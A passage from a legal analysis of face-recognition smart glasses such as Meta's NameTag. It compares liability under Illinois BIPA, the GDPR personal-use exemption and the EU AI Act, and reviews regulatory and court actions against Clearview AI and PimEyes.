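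Neither would be true of glasses that save unrecognised faces until they can be linked to a name, as NameTag may have been meant to do. Meta could argue that a faceprint without a name doesn't identify anyone, and that most saved faceprints would never be linked to one. But the Ninth Circuit agreed with an earlier ruling in the Apple case that the Act applies if a company could use the data to identify someone, even if it doesn't. A faceprint kept for later matching meets that test, so *Zellmer* would probably not protect this design.

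It would be more useful for glasses that have a small gallery of the wearer's contacts and delete every unmatched faceprint at once. But the court left open whether making a faceprint and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it. If the gallery held public profiles instead, most passers-by would already have a stored faceprint, and a momentary scan would be enough to name them.

The ruling may also carry limited weight in Illinois. The Ninth Circuit covers western states, and *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the court is not ordinarily considered the leading authority on an Illinois statute. The Seventh Circuit avoided the question in the Samsung case by assuming that the faceprints were biometric data. The question remains open in the Apple case, where Rosenstengel noted that Apple knows its users' names and email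 addresses and might combine them with the faceprints.

### Alvarez v. Meta and the training photographs

On 4 September 2026, Francisco Alvarez of Illinois and Jeremy Wahl of California, each with a child, filed a proposed class action in federal court in Chicago over what Meta allegedly did before anyone could wear the finished product. According to Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026), their complaint alleges that Meta used Facebook and Instagram pictures of users and non-users to train and test NameTag. Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), the law firm behind the suit, adds that Meta allegedly collected and stored biometric information from these pictures, and also used it for generative AI, without consent. These are one side's allegations, and Buchodi's analysis of the app does not show which photographs Meta trained the models on.

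If the allegations are true, on-device processing would be no defence. Training a face recognition network involves computing faceprints, and Meta would have done this on its own machines with its own copies of the pictures. Where the finished glasses store strangers' faceprints does not affect whether Meta collected Alvarez's faceprint during training. Unlike the amended Texas law, BIPA has no exemption for training AI.

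The plaintiffs would still have to prove that Meta used their pictures and that the resulting faceprints could identify them. The second point may be easier to prove for users, whose photographs appear next to their names, than for people who appear only in a friend's pictures. Meta could cite *Zellmer* against non-users if it kept their faceprints only briefly.

Where the conduct took place could be a larger obstacle. In *Vance v. Microsoft* (2022), Illinois residents sued over a research dataset that included faces from their Flickr photographs. Microsoft won without a trial because too little of what it did with the dataset had happened in Illinois. Meta may well have trained its models outside Illinois too, though the plaintiffs suing Meta can reply that it obtained the photographs from people in Illinois through a service it runs there.

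Meta could also rely on its terms of service, which choose California law. In February 2026, Judge Rosenstengel refused to apply that clause in a case about Facebook Messenger because doing so would violate fundamental Illinois policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Messenger Biometric Privacy Suit Will Stay in Illinois* (2026). The judge in Chicago does not have to follow her ruling. Non-users can argue more simply that they never agreed to the terms.

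The suit would help passers-by only indirectly. A victory would compensate people whose pictures Meta used in development, and a large enough award might make the company reconsider the feature. But a victory would not settle who is responsible when the glasses scan a passer-by whose photograph Meta never used.

### Four designs compared

The rulings suggest different answers in Illinois depending on where the gallery is and who fills it.

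| Design | Who would probably be liable | Main untested question |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer builds a gallery on the phone | The wearer | Does constant scanning differ from taking photographs? |
| The company sends a gallery to the phone | The company for people in the gallery, the wearer for other passers-by | Does control of the gallery bring control of passers-by's faceprints? |
| The company keeps the gallery on its servers | The company | Does deleting unmatched faceprints at once avoid the Act? |
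| A third-party app does the recognition | Whoever receives the pictures and computes the faceprints | Is the manufacturer responsible for apps it allows? |

If the wearer builds the gallery, the manufacturer is in a position close to Samsung's. It should avoid liability as long as it cannot access the faceprints and keeps no backup of them. The wearer would then be the one collecting them. BIPA covers individuals, but none of these rulings dealt with a private person who scanned strangers.

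This result fits one purpose of the Act well, because on-device processing keeps any single company from holding many people's biometric data. It does far less to protect someone who doesn't want a stranger wearing the glasses to learn their name.

The defence is much weaker if the company sends the gallery to the phone. If Meta computed faceprints from profile pictures on its own servers and sent them to wearers' phones, it would have both collected and disclosed the faceprints of everyone in the gallery. It could try to avoid this by sending only the photographs, which BIPA excludes, and letting each phone compute the faceprints. A court might not accept that, because Meta would still be choosing whose faces the phone could recognise.

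Passers-by who are not in such a gallery are a harder case. As in the Samsung case, the company would never receive their faceprints. But it could later add a name that identified a face saved without one. That is arguably a way to "use" the faceprint, and Samsung's customers never alleged that Samsung could use theirs.

The passer-by has her best claim when the gallery is on the company's server. The company receives her face, computes the faceprint and runs the search, so it can hardly argue that only the wearer was in control. Facebook ran Tag Suggestions this way and paid $650 million. The Siri case also shows the risk of sending biometric data to a server. The plaintiffs allege that Apple's devices made voiceprints and passed them to the company, which the *Barnett* court treated as an important difference from Face ID. An Illinois state judge has since let the case proceed for a class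 likely to number in the millions, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026).

With a third-party app, the manufacturer supplies little more than the camera. In *Bhavilai v. Microsoft*, a 2024 decision that the Seventh Circuit endorsed, a trial judge distinguished "providing the tool versus using the tool". That reasoning would probably protect Meta if someone repeated I-XRAY in Chicago. PimEyes, which computed the faceprints in that project, would be the more natural defendant. If the app did everything on the phone, its developer could also use Samsung's defence, leaving only the wearer to answer for the faceprint. The manufacturer's position might change if it reviewed a face recognition app, gave it access to the camera and took a share of the sales, but *Bhavilai* concerned a company's own software and did not address such a partnership.

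## Private wearers and the personal-use exemption in European law

The GDPR exempts some of what private people do for themselves, so a passer-by may be able to sue everyone involved except the wearer. In Illinois, by contrast, the wearer may be the only person she can sue. Regulators in different countries have disagreed about whether the GDPR exemption covers someone who identifies strangers in the street, and the question remains unsettled.

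Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so companies can never rely on it. Recital 18, one of the explanatory notes printed before the articles, gives letters, address books and social networking as examples. Without this exemption, someone who kept a list of friends' birthdays would need a legal basis for it, and any friend on the list could demand a copy of their data.

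### A parish website and a camera under the eaves

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, first limited the exemption in 2003. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, had made a web page for people preparing for confirmation. It described her and 18 colleagues, gave some of their phone numbers and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. She took the page down when colleagues objected, but a Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor. The Court of Justice held that the exemption covers only activities in private and family life, which do not include publishing information online for an indefinite number of people.

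In 2014 the Court went further in a case where nobody had published anything. František Ryneš, who lived in the Czech Republic, had put a camera under the eaves of his home after several attacks on it. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the front door of the house opposite, and only he could see the recordings. When someone broke a window with a catapult, the police used the footage to identify two suspects, and one of them complained that the filming was unlawful. The Court held that the exemption did not apply, because a camera that covers even part of a public space is "directed outwards from the private setting" of its owner.

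Falling outside the exemption did not make the filming illegal. Ryneš had to meet the duties of a data controller, but the Court noted that protecting his family and property could be a legitimate reason to film.

Both judgments interpreted a 1995 directive that contained almost the same exemption. A 2018 judgment interpreted the same directive in a case about Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes on the people they visited door to door. The Court held that preaching to strangers reaches beyond the preacher's private life. It also repeated that an activity extending even partly into a public space is not purely personal, although this case involved no camera.

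### How much a worn camera resembles a fixed one

Read literally, the Ryneš judgment means the personal-use exemption would rarely cover smart glasses, since the camera on any pair worn in the street covers a public space. Hamburg's data protection authority takes roughly this view. Krempl (2026) reports in *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* that the authority believes anyone who films uninvolved third parties, or lets Meta train AI on the recordings, loses the exemption. The authority sees hardly any legal basis for everyday use in public unless Meta improves the design and default settings.

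The law firm Noerr disagrees, arguing in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* that the exemption depends on why someone processes data and that the place is only one factor. A person recording a holiday memory has the same purpose whether they use a phone or glasses. The firm adds that Ryneš's camera watched one place continuously and indiscriminately, while people normally use wearable cameras occasionally and on the move. It also compares the German debate to the outcry over Google Street View, when Google blurred entire streets in Germany. Hamburg's authority has since ended the automatic blurring.

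Noerr is right about the holiday video. The EDPB's guidelines on video devices, finalised in 2020, treat a tourist who films a trip and shows the footage only to friends and family as exempt, even though most of the footage may come from public places. If the Ryneš rule applied to every camera in a street, the tourist would need a legal basis for filming each stranger in the background. Noerr's point about movement is weaker, because the Jehovah's Witnesses were also moving.

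Noerr accepts that the exemption should depend on how far the processing interferes with other people's rights, and on its scale and context. The firm's article describes "targeted recordings of individuals" and indiscriminate filming outside ordinary social settings as unacceptable on any device. It doesn't discuss face recognition, but its test would probably not protect much of it, because looking up one stranger is targeted and scanning everyone in view is indiscriminate.

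The 2020 guidelines suggest a similar assessment for cameras at home, based on whether the user has a personal relationship with the person filmed, whether the scale or frequency of filming looks professional, and how badly the filming could affect that person. These factors distinguish between the possible uses of smart glasses better than a rule about public space does.

### A forgotten name, a stranger on a train and a posted clip

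Suppose a man at a street market greets a woman by name and she can't remember his. Her glasses search her personal gallery, which is much like an address book with faces, and show her his name. She knows the man and looks him up only once, so it is hard to see how the search harms him. Under Noerr's reading she is exempt, and a sensible regulator would probably agree.

The exemption is harder to claim if the glasses found him by scanning every shopper in view instead of waiting for her to ask, because her position is then closer to that of Ryneš. At a dinner party in her own home, she would be exempt on either reading.

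Suppose a man on a train looks at the woman opposite, and his glasses show her name and employer. He tells nobody and forgets both by evening. A defender of the exemption can argue that idle curiosity is a purely personal purpose. If he had overheard her name and typed it into a search engine, few lawyers would say that the GDPR applied to him.

But he has no relationship with her, and she could be badly affected if he is not as harmless as he seems. Ryneš also kept his recordings to himself and had a much better reason for making them. The Court would probably hold that the exemption does not cover the man on the train, but it has not yet decided such a case.

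In its October statement, the EDPB wrote that the exemption "must, however, be narrowly construed" and cited the Ryneš judgment. Its examples of exempt use are sharing a picture only with a family member or friend, and translation in a private context. It treats posting to a public account and official, professional or political activity as outside the exemption. The statement does not settle the case of the man on the train, who fits neither set of examples.

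If he posts a clip of her with her name, the Lindqvist judgment applies and he is a controller. The Court confirmed this for video in 2019 in the case of Sergejs Buivids, who had filmed officers in a Latvian police station and put the film on YouTube. It added that the film might count as journalism, for which national laws can relax the rules. A wearer who exposed a violent officer could try that defence, but it would be a poor fit for someone who surprises women by saying their names to gain followers. Sending the clip to a private chat with 200 members falls between personal use and publication.

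The posted clip is therefore the clearest breach, and also the one the woman is most likely to discover.

If the wearer is exempt, the stranger may still have rights under national law. The CNPD explains that people in Luxembourg have a right to control the use of their image. The main subject of a photograph must consent to it, at least implicitly. For a general scene, it is usually enough to inform the people in it. This right belongs to people who appear in the pictures, so it may do little for a stranger whom the glasses identify before deleting the frame.

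Criminal law offers less protection in the street. In Luxembourg, secretly recording someone in a place closed to the public can lead to a year in prison and a fine of €5,000. France has a similar offence, which also concerns private places and, according to the CNIL, carries a maximum of one year in prison and a €45,000 fine. The French civil code protects privacy in public too, but the woman would have to discover what had happened and bring a claim.

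### When a company is responsible for a private search

Under the last sentence of Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that "provide the means" for personal or household activities. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions. A company that searches its gallery on behalf of the man on the train is therefore covered, even if he is exempt.

Under the recital, a company that supplies the means of filming still has legal duties only if it helps decide why and how to process the data, or acts as a processor. A shop does not process anyone's data by selling a camera, so the sale does not make it a controller.

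A manufacturer that runs the search on its own servers would almost certainly meet this test. In a similar example from the EDPB, the provider of an AI assistant analyses an image from the glasses to answer the wearer's question, and other people appear in the image. The manufacturer would also be a controller for everyone it enrolled in a gallery, because it chose whose faces the glasses could recognise. The EDPB wrote in its press release that neither a producer nor an app provider "can transfer their obligations to users", so the manufacturer cannot pass on its duties as a controller by telling wearers to warn people.

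On-device processing is harder to assess, but it protects a company less in the EU than it protected Samsung in Illinois, because a company can be a joint controller under EU law without having access to the data. In the Jehovah's Witnesses case, the Court held that the religious community could be jointly responsible for its members' notes without having seen them, because it organised and encouraged the preaching.

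A passer-by's lawyer could use the same reasoning against a manufacturer, because the company would have decided that the glasses compare every face in view, how long they keep unmatched faces and what the wearer sees. The company could reply that it only sells a tool, whereas the community wanted the preaching done for its own purposes. Recital 78 gives the company some support, because it only encourages product makers to take data protection into account, which would be odd if they were already controllers of everything their products did.

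The manufacturer's reply is fairly convincing if the wearer builds a personal gallery on the phone and the company receives nothing. It is much less convincing if the company sends names or faceprints to the phone, as the design of Meta's database would have allowed, because the company would then continue to influence whom the glasses identify.

The developer of a separate app is in a similar position. If the developer's server receives a picture and computes a faceprint, as PimEyes did for the Harvard students, the developer is a controller or at least a processor. If the app does everything on the phone, the developer can argue that it only supplied a tool. As in Illinois, it would be hard to hold the glasses' manufacturer responsible for an app that it only allowed to use the camera.

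The wearer decides whom to look at and whether to turn recognition on, so he is also a controller unless he is exempt. He may share that role with a company, in which case each is responsible for the part of the processing it helped decide.

A passer-by is least protected when the wearer is exempt and the manufacturer has only supplied a tool, because neither then owes her anything under the GDPR. But a gallery of faces will rarely include a stranger's name unless a company has filled it, and anyone who collects faceprints in bulk can hardly claim that this is a household activity.

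### Whether any exception in Article 9 fits a passer-by

To identify people by their faces, a controller needs an exception under Article 9 as well as the legal basis that any processing requires. Filming alone does not usually require an exception. As in Illinois, an ordinary photograph is not biometric data, but a faceprint computed from it to identify someone is.

Article 9 has ten exceptions, but most of them, such as those for employment law and medical care, don't concern strangers in the street. The most relevant exception is explicit consent, which the passer-by hasn't given. The wearer also cannot identify her first and ask for consent afterwards. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the EDPB's view that consent obtained after a recording "would not be valid".

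Another exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines, walking down a street with an uncovered face does not meet this test, because entering a camera's view does not show that somebody intends to publish sensitive data. A company would have a more plausible argument about people with public profiles, who have published photographs of their faces, but the glasses also need a new faceprint from the street, which those people have not published.

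The exception for legal claims is more promising in a few cases. A woman who has been attacked could say that she needs her attacker's name to sue him. Some wearers already think of the glasses as a way to collect proof. *The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026), an interview-based sociological report commissioned by the EDPB, describes the glasses as instruments for "the daily administration of evidence". Still, the exception covers only what a claim requires. It might allow the woman to identify one man after an attack, but not to scan everyone she passes in case one of them attacks her.

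A wearer who finds an unconscious man on the pavement could rely on the exception for vital interests, which applies when someone is unable to consent. The exception for substantial public interest needs a basis in EU or national law, and such a law is unlikely to cover a private person's curiosity.

Glasses can breach Article 9 by scanning strangers to find the wearer's friends, even if every friend in the gallery has consented. The 2020 guidelines describe a hotel that uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed to be in the gallery, but the system is unlawful unless every other guest it scans has agreed too. The result should be the same for any controller when glasses scan people on a pavement to find the wearer's friends. The example covers even a guest whose face the system checks and then ignores, a case that the Ninth Circuit left open under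 BIPA.

The wearer's legal position therefore depends heavily on whether the exemption applies. If it does, the GDPR requires nothing of him. Otherwise he needs an exception that he will almost never have, and without one he cannot lawfully identify strangers, however careful he is. Ryneš, by contrast, could at least argue for his right to film.

EU governments are now considering changes to the GDPR. Soares reports that member states support recognising a company's legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI, which could make it easier for Meta to train on footage from the glasses. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 included a new Article 9 exception for verifying a person's identity when that person keeps control of the biometric data. This would suit someone unlocking a phone, but a passer-by has no control over biometric data in a wearer's glasses.

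### Ticket inspectors with body cameras

The Court's judgment of 18 December 2025 in case C-422/24 is the closest it has come to ruling on smart glasses. Stockholm's public transport company had given its ticket inspectors body cameras to deter violence and help confirm the identity of passengers who had to pay a penalty fare. The cameras filmed continuously and erased the footage after a minute or so unless the inspector pressed a button to keep it. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the company 16 million kronor, partly for giving passengers too little information.

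The dispute before the Court was about when the company had to inform the passengers. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from the person concerned must inform them at the time of collection. Article 14, which covers data from other sources, allows up to a month and waives the duty if informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The company argued that Article 14 applied because the passengers had not provided any data themselves.

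The Court held that Article 13 applied. A controller can collect data from people who do not knowingly provide it, and a camera pointed at a passenger collects data from that passenger. If Article 14 applied, the Court reasoned, a company could film people without telling them at the time, which would make hidden surveillance possible.

The Court accepted that passengers can be informed in layers, with the most important points on a warning sign and the rest somewhere they can easily find it, so the inspector does not have to explain everything before each ticket check. Together, the layers must cover what Article 13 requires: who the controller is, why it is filming and on what legal basis, who will receive the footage, how long it will be kept and what rights people have.

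The judgment applies to a manufacturer that is a controller for what the glasses film, and to a wearer who has lost the personal-use exemption. It does not deal with the exemption itself, which a transport company could never claim. Neither the manufacturer nor the wearer can use the effort of informing a crowd as an excuse for not doing so. A transport company can put a sign on the carriage door, but a wearer on a pavement has no fixed place for one. A recording light may show that the camera is on, but not who is filming or why.

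### What regulators said in 2026

European regulators noticed the problem long before Meta wrote code for NameTag. According to the G7 compendium, EU regulators and the UK's ICO warned in 2014 that wearers who put recordings online would generally lose the personal-use exemption. The EDPS (2019), which supervises the EU's own institutions, listed face recognition among the concerns about smart glasses. The 2026 statements are more detailed but contain little about private individuals who identify strangers.

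| Source | On private wearers | On face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB, October | Exempt for purely personal use, read narrowly | A high risk in public spaces that raises "unprecedented questions" |
| CNIL action plan, June | Use is in principle subject to the GDPR; wearers should tell people nearby | Not mentioned |
| CNPD guidance | Filming passers-by probably falls under the GDPR | Prohibited in principle under Article 9 |
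| G7 compendium, June | Exemption generally lost when recordings go online | Biometric data needs explicit consent in several countries |

The CNPD is the clearest on both points. It warns that a private person who wants to film on public roads could face "serious difficulties" in showing a legal basis. The CNIL's plan consists mostly of advice to wearers and a promise to work with other European regulators. That cooperation led to the EDPB's October statement, which is preliminary and not binding.

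Reuter (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*, reports that staff at Hamburg's data protection authority took apart a first-generation Ray-Ban Meta and concluded that people may use it only in exceptional cases. The authority also found that the glasses are designed to support face recognition, according to Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*. Part of the evidence is a set of empty database tables for faces that the authority found in the app, according to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*. Since most of NameTag had been removed three months earlier, the empty tables show that Meta had prepared for the feature but not that it ever identified anyone.

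Sweden and Latvia are more relaxed. Under the Swedish guidance, as Noerr summarises it, glasses are comparable to phones, filming in public is generally allowed, and the GDPR becomes relevant when someone shares the recording widely. Latvia's regulator also says that recording in public with smart glasses is not prohibited. A tourist filming a street scene for a family album could therefore be exempt in Stockholm but a controller in Hamburg. These differences concern only filming, however, and a regulator that allows filming has not thereby approved searching for the names of the people filmed.

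By early December 2026, no European data protection authority appeared to have fined a manufacturer over smart glasses or ordered it to stop selling them. Hamburg's commissioner announced in July that he intended to ban the use of Meta's glasses in public. Germany's federal network agency, which can act against disguised spying devices, declined to ban smart glasses, according to Hardwareluxx's *Smart Glasses: Bundesnetzagentur lehnt Verbot ab*. The compendium's short list of regulators' activities in June included no decision against any glasses. The only product listed was a memory aid for smart glasses, which the ICO had accepted into a programme that helps developers comply with the law.

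The Dutch regulator came closest to condemning the product. Soares reports that on 19 November, after examining six models, it advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now and urged venue owners to ban them. The advice is not binding, but a week later Dutch campaign and consumer groups asked judges in Amsterdam to halt sales of Meta's glasses, and they expect a ruling by 24 December. In Germany, the federation of consumer organisations has sued Ray-Ban for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law.

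### The AI Act's ban on live identification by police

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, but only for law enforcement, so the ban does not cover private wearers of smart glasses. Glasses that name strangers otherwise fit the definition of remote biometric identification very well, because it covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database.

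A police officer who wore such glasses on patrol would therefore normally break the law. The Act allows exceptions to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it beforehand except in an emergency. The Act regulates real-time identification more strictly than matching faces hours later, as the Edmonton police did in their trial.

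The ban does not apply to a private wearer. Article 2(10) also exempts him from the duties of a "deployer", the Act's word for whoever uses an AI system, as long as the activity is purely personal and non-professional. The GDPR's exemption is worded differently, so someone who posts a stranger's name for fun, without earning anything, loses that exemption but may well keep the Act's.

This exemption does not cover the manufacturer. The AI Act classes remote biometric identification systems as high-risk, so whoever puts one on the market must assess its risks, test its accuracy, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties could force a company to find out how often, and for whom, its glasses give the wrong name, but they do not require the passer-by's consent.

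They do not apply yet either. The Act's 2026 amendments moved their start to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendments do not appear to extend the police ban to private wearers. The Act separately bans building face databases by untargeted scraping. That ban applies to companies as well as the police and could affect the gallery.

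The Act deliberately leaves private identification to the GDPR. According to a recital, Article 9 already prohibits such identification outside law enforcement, with limited exceptions, and national regulators have used that prohibition. This is true of companies, but it does not account for wearers who may fall outside Article 9 altogether under the personal-use exemption.

Some politicians want a clearer rule. Hamburg's parliament voted in September for a ban on smart glasses in public transport and swimming pools, and it also wants a federal law against face recognition, according to Euractiv's *Hambourg s'apprête à interdire les lunettes connectées dans les transports en commun*. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, agreed at a ministers' meeting around the start of December that the glasses need safeguards, but Soares reports that she expressed confidence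 in the existing rules.

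## Face databases built from scraped photographs

Smart glasses can name a stranger only if that person's face is in the database they search, and databases built from the open web include the most strangers. The maker of the glasses doesn't have to supply the database. The Harvard students could use ordinary Ray-Bans because PimEyes had already collected faces from the web and let anyone search them.

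### What Clearview and PimEyes collect

Clearview AI, an American company, builds its database with an image crawler, a program that searches public web pages for faces. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, Iyer (2026) wrote for British Columbia's Court of Appeal that Clearview copies each picture containing a face, along with the page's title, address and description, computes a faceprint and stores all of it indefinitely. A customer who uploads a photograph gets back the stored pictures with a matching faceprint and links to the pages they came from. Clearview doesn't need to know the person's name, because it often appears on the linked page.

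Fortune (2020) reported that Clearview had 3 billion images from sites such as Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. By 2023 it had 30 billion, and it now advertises more than 70 billion, according to Biometric Update. If these figures are right, the company has added roughly 12 billion images a year since 2023.

Clearview's early clients included Walmart and the NBA, but it now sells mainly to police and other government agencies. ICE signed a $9.2 million contract in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. US Customs and Border Protection signed a deal in February, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). Clearview is also testing a tool that uses a face match to look for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search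 the web and piece together your life*. I-XRAY did some of this, but Clearview's tool would go to agencies that can detain people.

Anyone can use PimEyes. Koever (2026) reports in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* that a subscription in Germany costs €32.90 a month and allows up to 75 searches a day, or about 1.5 cents a search if all are used. Within that limit, a wearer could look up everyone in a railway carriage, but not everyone in a station. Biometric Update wrote in 2022, when campaigners complained about PimEyes, that it draws on blogs and news sites but not social media. Like Clearview, it returns pictures and links instead of names.

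ICE pays for Clearview. Activists, in turn, have used PimEyes to identify at least 20 ICE officers, according to a letter of complaint that US Senator Blackburn (2025) sent to PimEyes. One activist claimed that the software could identify a masked officer if 35% of the face was visible.

### Whether a public photograph is free to measure

Clearview's first defence is that the photographs were already public. The argument is that anyone may look at a picture on an open web page and recognise the person in it, so a computer should not need permission to do the same.

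In a joint report in February 2021, four Canadian privacy commissioners rejected Clearview's argument that any public web page counts as a publication under British Columbia's rules. Those rules let a company collect personal information without consent if it appears in a publication open to the public, such as a magazine, book or newspaper. The commissioners reasoned that people can change or remove what they post on social media, and would lose that control if every public page counted as a publication. Iyer upheld this reading in February 2026, adding that social media content is created by its users, whereas a newspaper's content is created by its authors.

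This answer depends on the wording of one regulation. The online edition of a local newspaper may well count as a "publication", so a company that scraped pictures only from news sites could have a better claim to the exemption than Clearview did.

Clearview would still need a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and the commissioners found that it had none. Its use of the pictures was unrelated to why people had posted them, it had taken them without the websites' knowledge, and it could harm people by exposing them to investigation, misidentification or a data breach. Most of those people would never have any connection with a crime. Clearview said that it was helping the police, but also that the police were responsible for any harm from a prosecution. Iyer noted the tension between these claims and agreed with the commissioners that the real purpose was commercial.

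Clearview had neither consent from the people in its database nor a contract with them, so its best remaining option for a legal basis under the GDPR was to argue that its legitimate interests outweighed theirs. The French authority, the CNIL, rejected this in October 2022, reasoning that people who put pictures online do not expect a company to use those pictures to build a police search tool. The Italian and Greek authorities had found Clearview's processing unlawful earlier that year, and the Dutch authority did so in September 2024.

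The Italian, Greek and Dutch decisions also relied on Article 9. A person who makes a photograph public does not thereby make public the faceprint that Clearview created from it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that Italy's authority also found breaches of two other principles, which require companies to use data only for compatible purposes and to delete it when they no longer need it. Both principles are hard to reconcile with keeping wedding photographs indefinitely in a face recognition database.

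Those three authorities also faulted Clearview for not telling people what it was doing. A scraper has some excuse, because it has a face and a web address but usually no way to contact the person. Article 14's exception for disproportionate effort may apply, but the company must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. It must also answer people who ask what data it holds on them, and the Greek case began with a complaint about such a request.

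Australia's privacy commissioner reached a similar conclusion in 2021. She found that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means, and she rejected the claim that posting a picture amounted to consent. An Australian tribunal agreed in 2023 that the company had needed consent.

These regulators applied different laws, and some of their findings overlap more than they reinforce each other. But they all distinguished the photograph from the faceprint, as the Illinois judges did in the Google and Shutterfly cases. That seems right, because people must already know a woman to recognise her in a holiday picture, but a faceprint made from it lets strangers find the picture.

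### The comparison with Google

Clearview's second defence is that it works like any other search engine. Google also copies billions of pages without asking the people who appear on them, stores an index and returns links. Clearview argues that if this is lawful, an index of faces is lawful too.

In Europe, the comparison with a search engine does not exempt Clearview from data protection law. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google is itself a controller of the personal data in its search results, and that people can sometimes require it to remove links from a search for their name. An index of faceprints also has to meet Article 9.

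A stranger on a train who doesn't know a woman's name cannot look her up by name on Google, but a face search engine needs only an image of her face. Website owners can also ask ordinary search engines not to crawl their sites, and the large search engines generally comply. But Clearview kept collecting photographs after Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn demanded in letters that it stop.

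Still, the comparison exposes a problem with broad privacy laws. If a company needs consent to collect any personal information from a public web page, ordinary search engines also risk breaking the law. This concern led a judge in Alberta to give Clearview its best result so far.

### Scraping as protected speech

Clearview's third defence is that collecting public pictures, analysing them and reporting the results is a form of expression. In the United States, this defence relies on the First Amendment. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing, and wrote that creating and sharing information is speech. A faceprint is information, so on this view a state cannot easily forbid a company to make one.

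The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under BIPA in a state court in Chicago, and in August 2021 the judge refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the First Amendment gave Clearview's work some protection. But because BIPA applies to anyone who makes a faceprint, whatever they want to say with it, she used a less demanding test than the one for laws that target a particular message. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict more speech than necessary. She found that BIPA met this test because Clearview could still copy and display the photographs and needed consent only for the faceprints.

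A federal judge in Chicago reached the same conclusion in another case in 2022. Both rulings came early in their cases, and the parties settled the ACLU's case before a higher court could review that decision. The reasoning is still persuasive because it leaves journalists and archivists free to use the pictures.

Clearview did better in Alberta. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, Justice Feasby agreed with the province's commissioner that social media did not count as "publicly available" under the regulation. But he held in 2025 that the consent rules, read that way, unjustifiably limited freedom of expression under Canada's Charter of Rights. The lawyer Sookman (2025) called the ruling a "bombshell" because it suggested that search engines could freely use what people publish about themselves.

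The Alberta ruling on Clearview gives face databases only limited help. The law firm Dentons points out that a company must still have a reasonable purpose, and Clearview could fail on that ground even if it never needed consent. Alberta's law also covered all kinds of personal information, so the judge had to consider its effect on ordinary search engines, whereas Illinois's BIPA covers only biometric data. This difference in scope explains the different outcomes at least as much as any disagreement about faceprints does.

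The British Columbia court did not settle the question for Canada. Iyer held that the commissioner did not need to use the Charter to interpret an unambiguous rule, which is different from deciding whether the rule violates the Charter. Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada in April to hear an appeal, according to the court's *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). Clearview is also challenging the Quebec commissioner's order, and the Ontario Bar Association found no ruling yet on the merits in that case.

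### The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build or enlarge a face recognition database by "untargeted scraping" of pictures from websites or security cameras. The ban covers companies that sell such systems and those that use them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban has no exception for the police.

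In guidelines published the same month, the European Commission explained that scraping is untargeted if it works "like a 'vacuum cleaner'", taking in as much as possible without looking for particular people. Scraping can be untargeted even if the crawler respects websites' opt-outs. Collecting pictures of one wanted criminal, or of a defined group of trafficking victims, is targeted and therefore allowed under this article. But a company cannot get round the ban by scraping one group after another until it has everybody.

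The Commission also wrote that posting a picture of oneself on social media is not consent to being in a face recognition database. As an example of a prohibited system, it described a company that collects faces from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Venmo, stores them with their web addresses and matches them to customers' uploads. This evidently refers to Clearview, though the Commission doesn't name it.

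It is less clear whether the ban covers PimEyes. Biometric Update reports that the company's owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, told Senator Blackburn that PimEyes is "not biometric facial recognition" but an "image-to-image similarity search", and that it keeps no database of faceprints "tied to identities". The guidelines partly support him. They classify a system that receives a picture and then searches the internet for that face as targeted scraping, and they call it doubtful that its matches would form a database.

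PimEyes can hardly fit that passage, which would suit a service that started looking only after a customer uploaded a picture. Its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, advertises a search of billions of images with results in under five seconds. Nobody could download and measure that many pictures so quickly, so PimEyes must have indexed the faces beforehand. The page also calls the product "an advanced face recognition search engine", which is hard to reconcile with what Gobronidze told the senator.

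Leaving out names does little to take a database outside the ban either. The guidelines define a face recognition database as any organised collection that software can use to match a face, even if it also serves other purposes. The definition doesn't require names. Clearview also returns links, and the Commission's example would make little sense if returning links were enough to escape the ban.

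Three other gaps are more serious:

- A company may keep a gallery that it built before February 2025, as long as it doesn't add to it by untargeted scraping. The GDPR still applies to that gallery, though it becomes less useful as people age.
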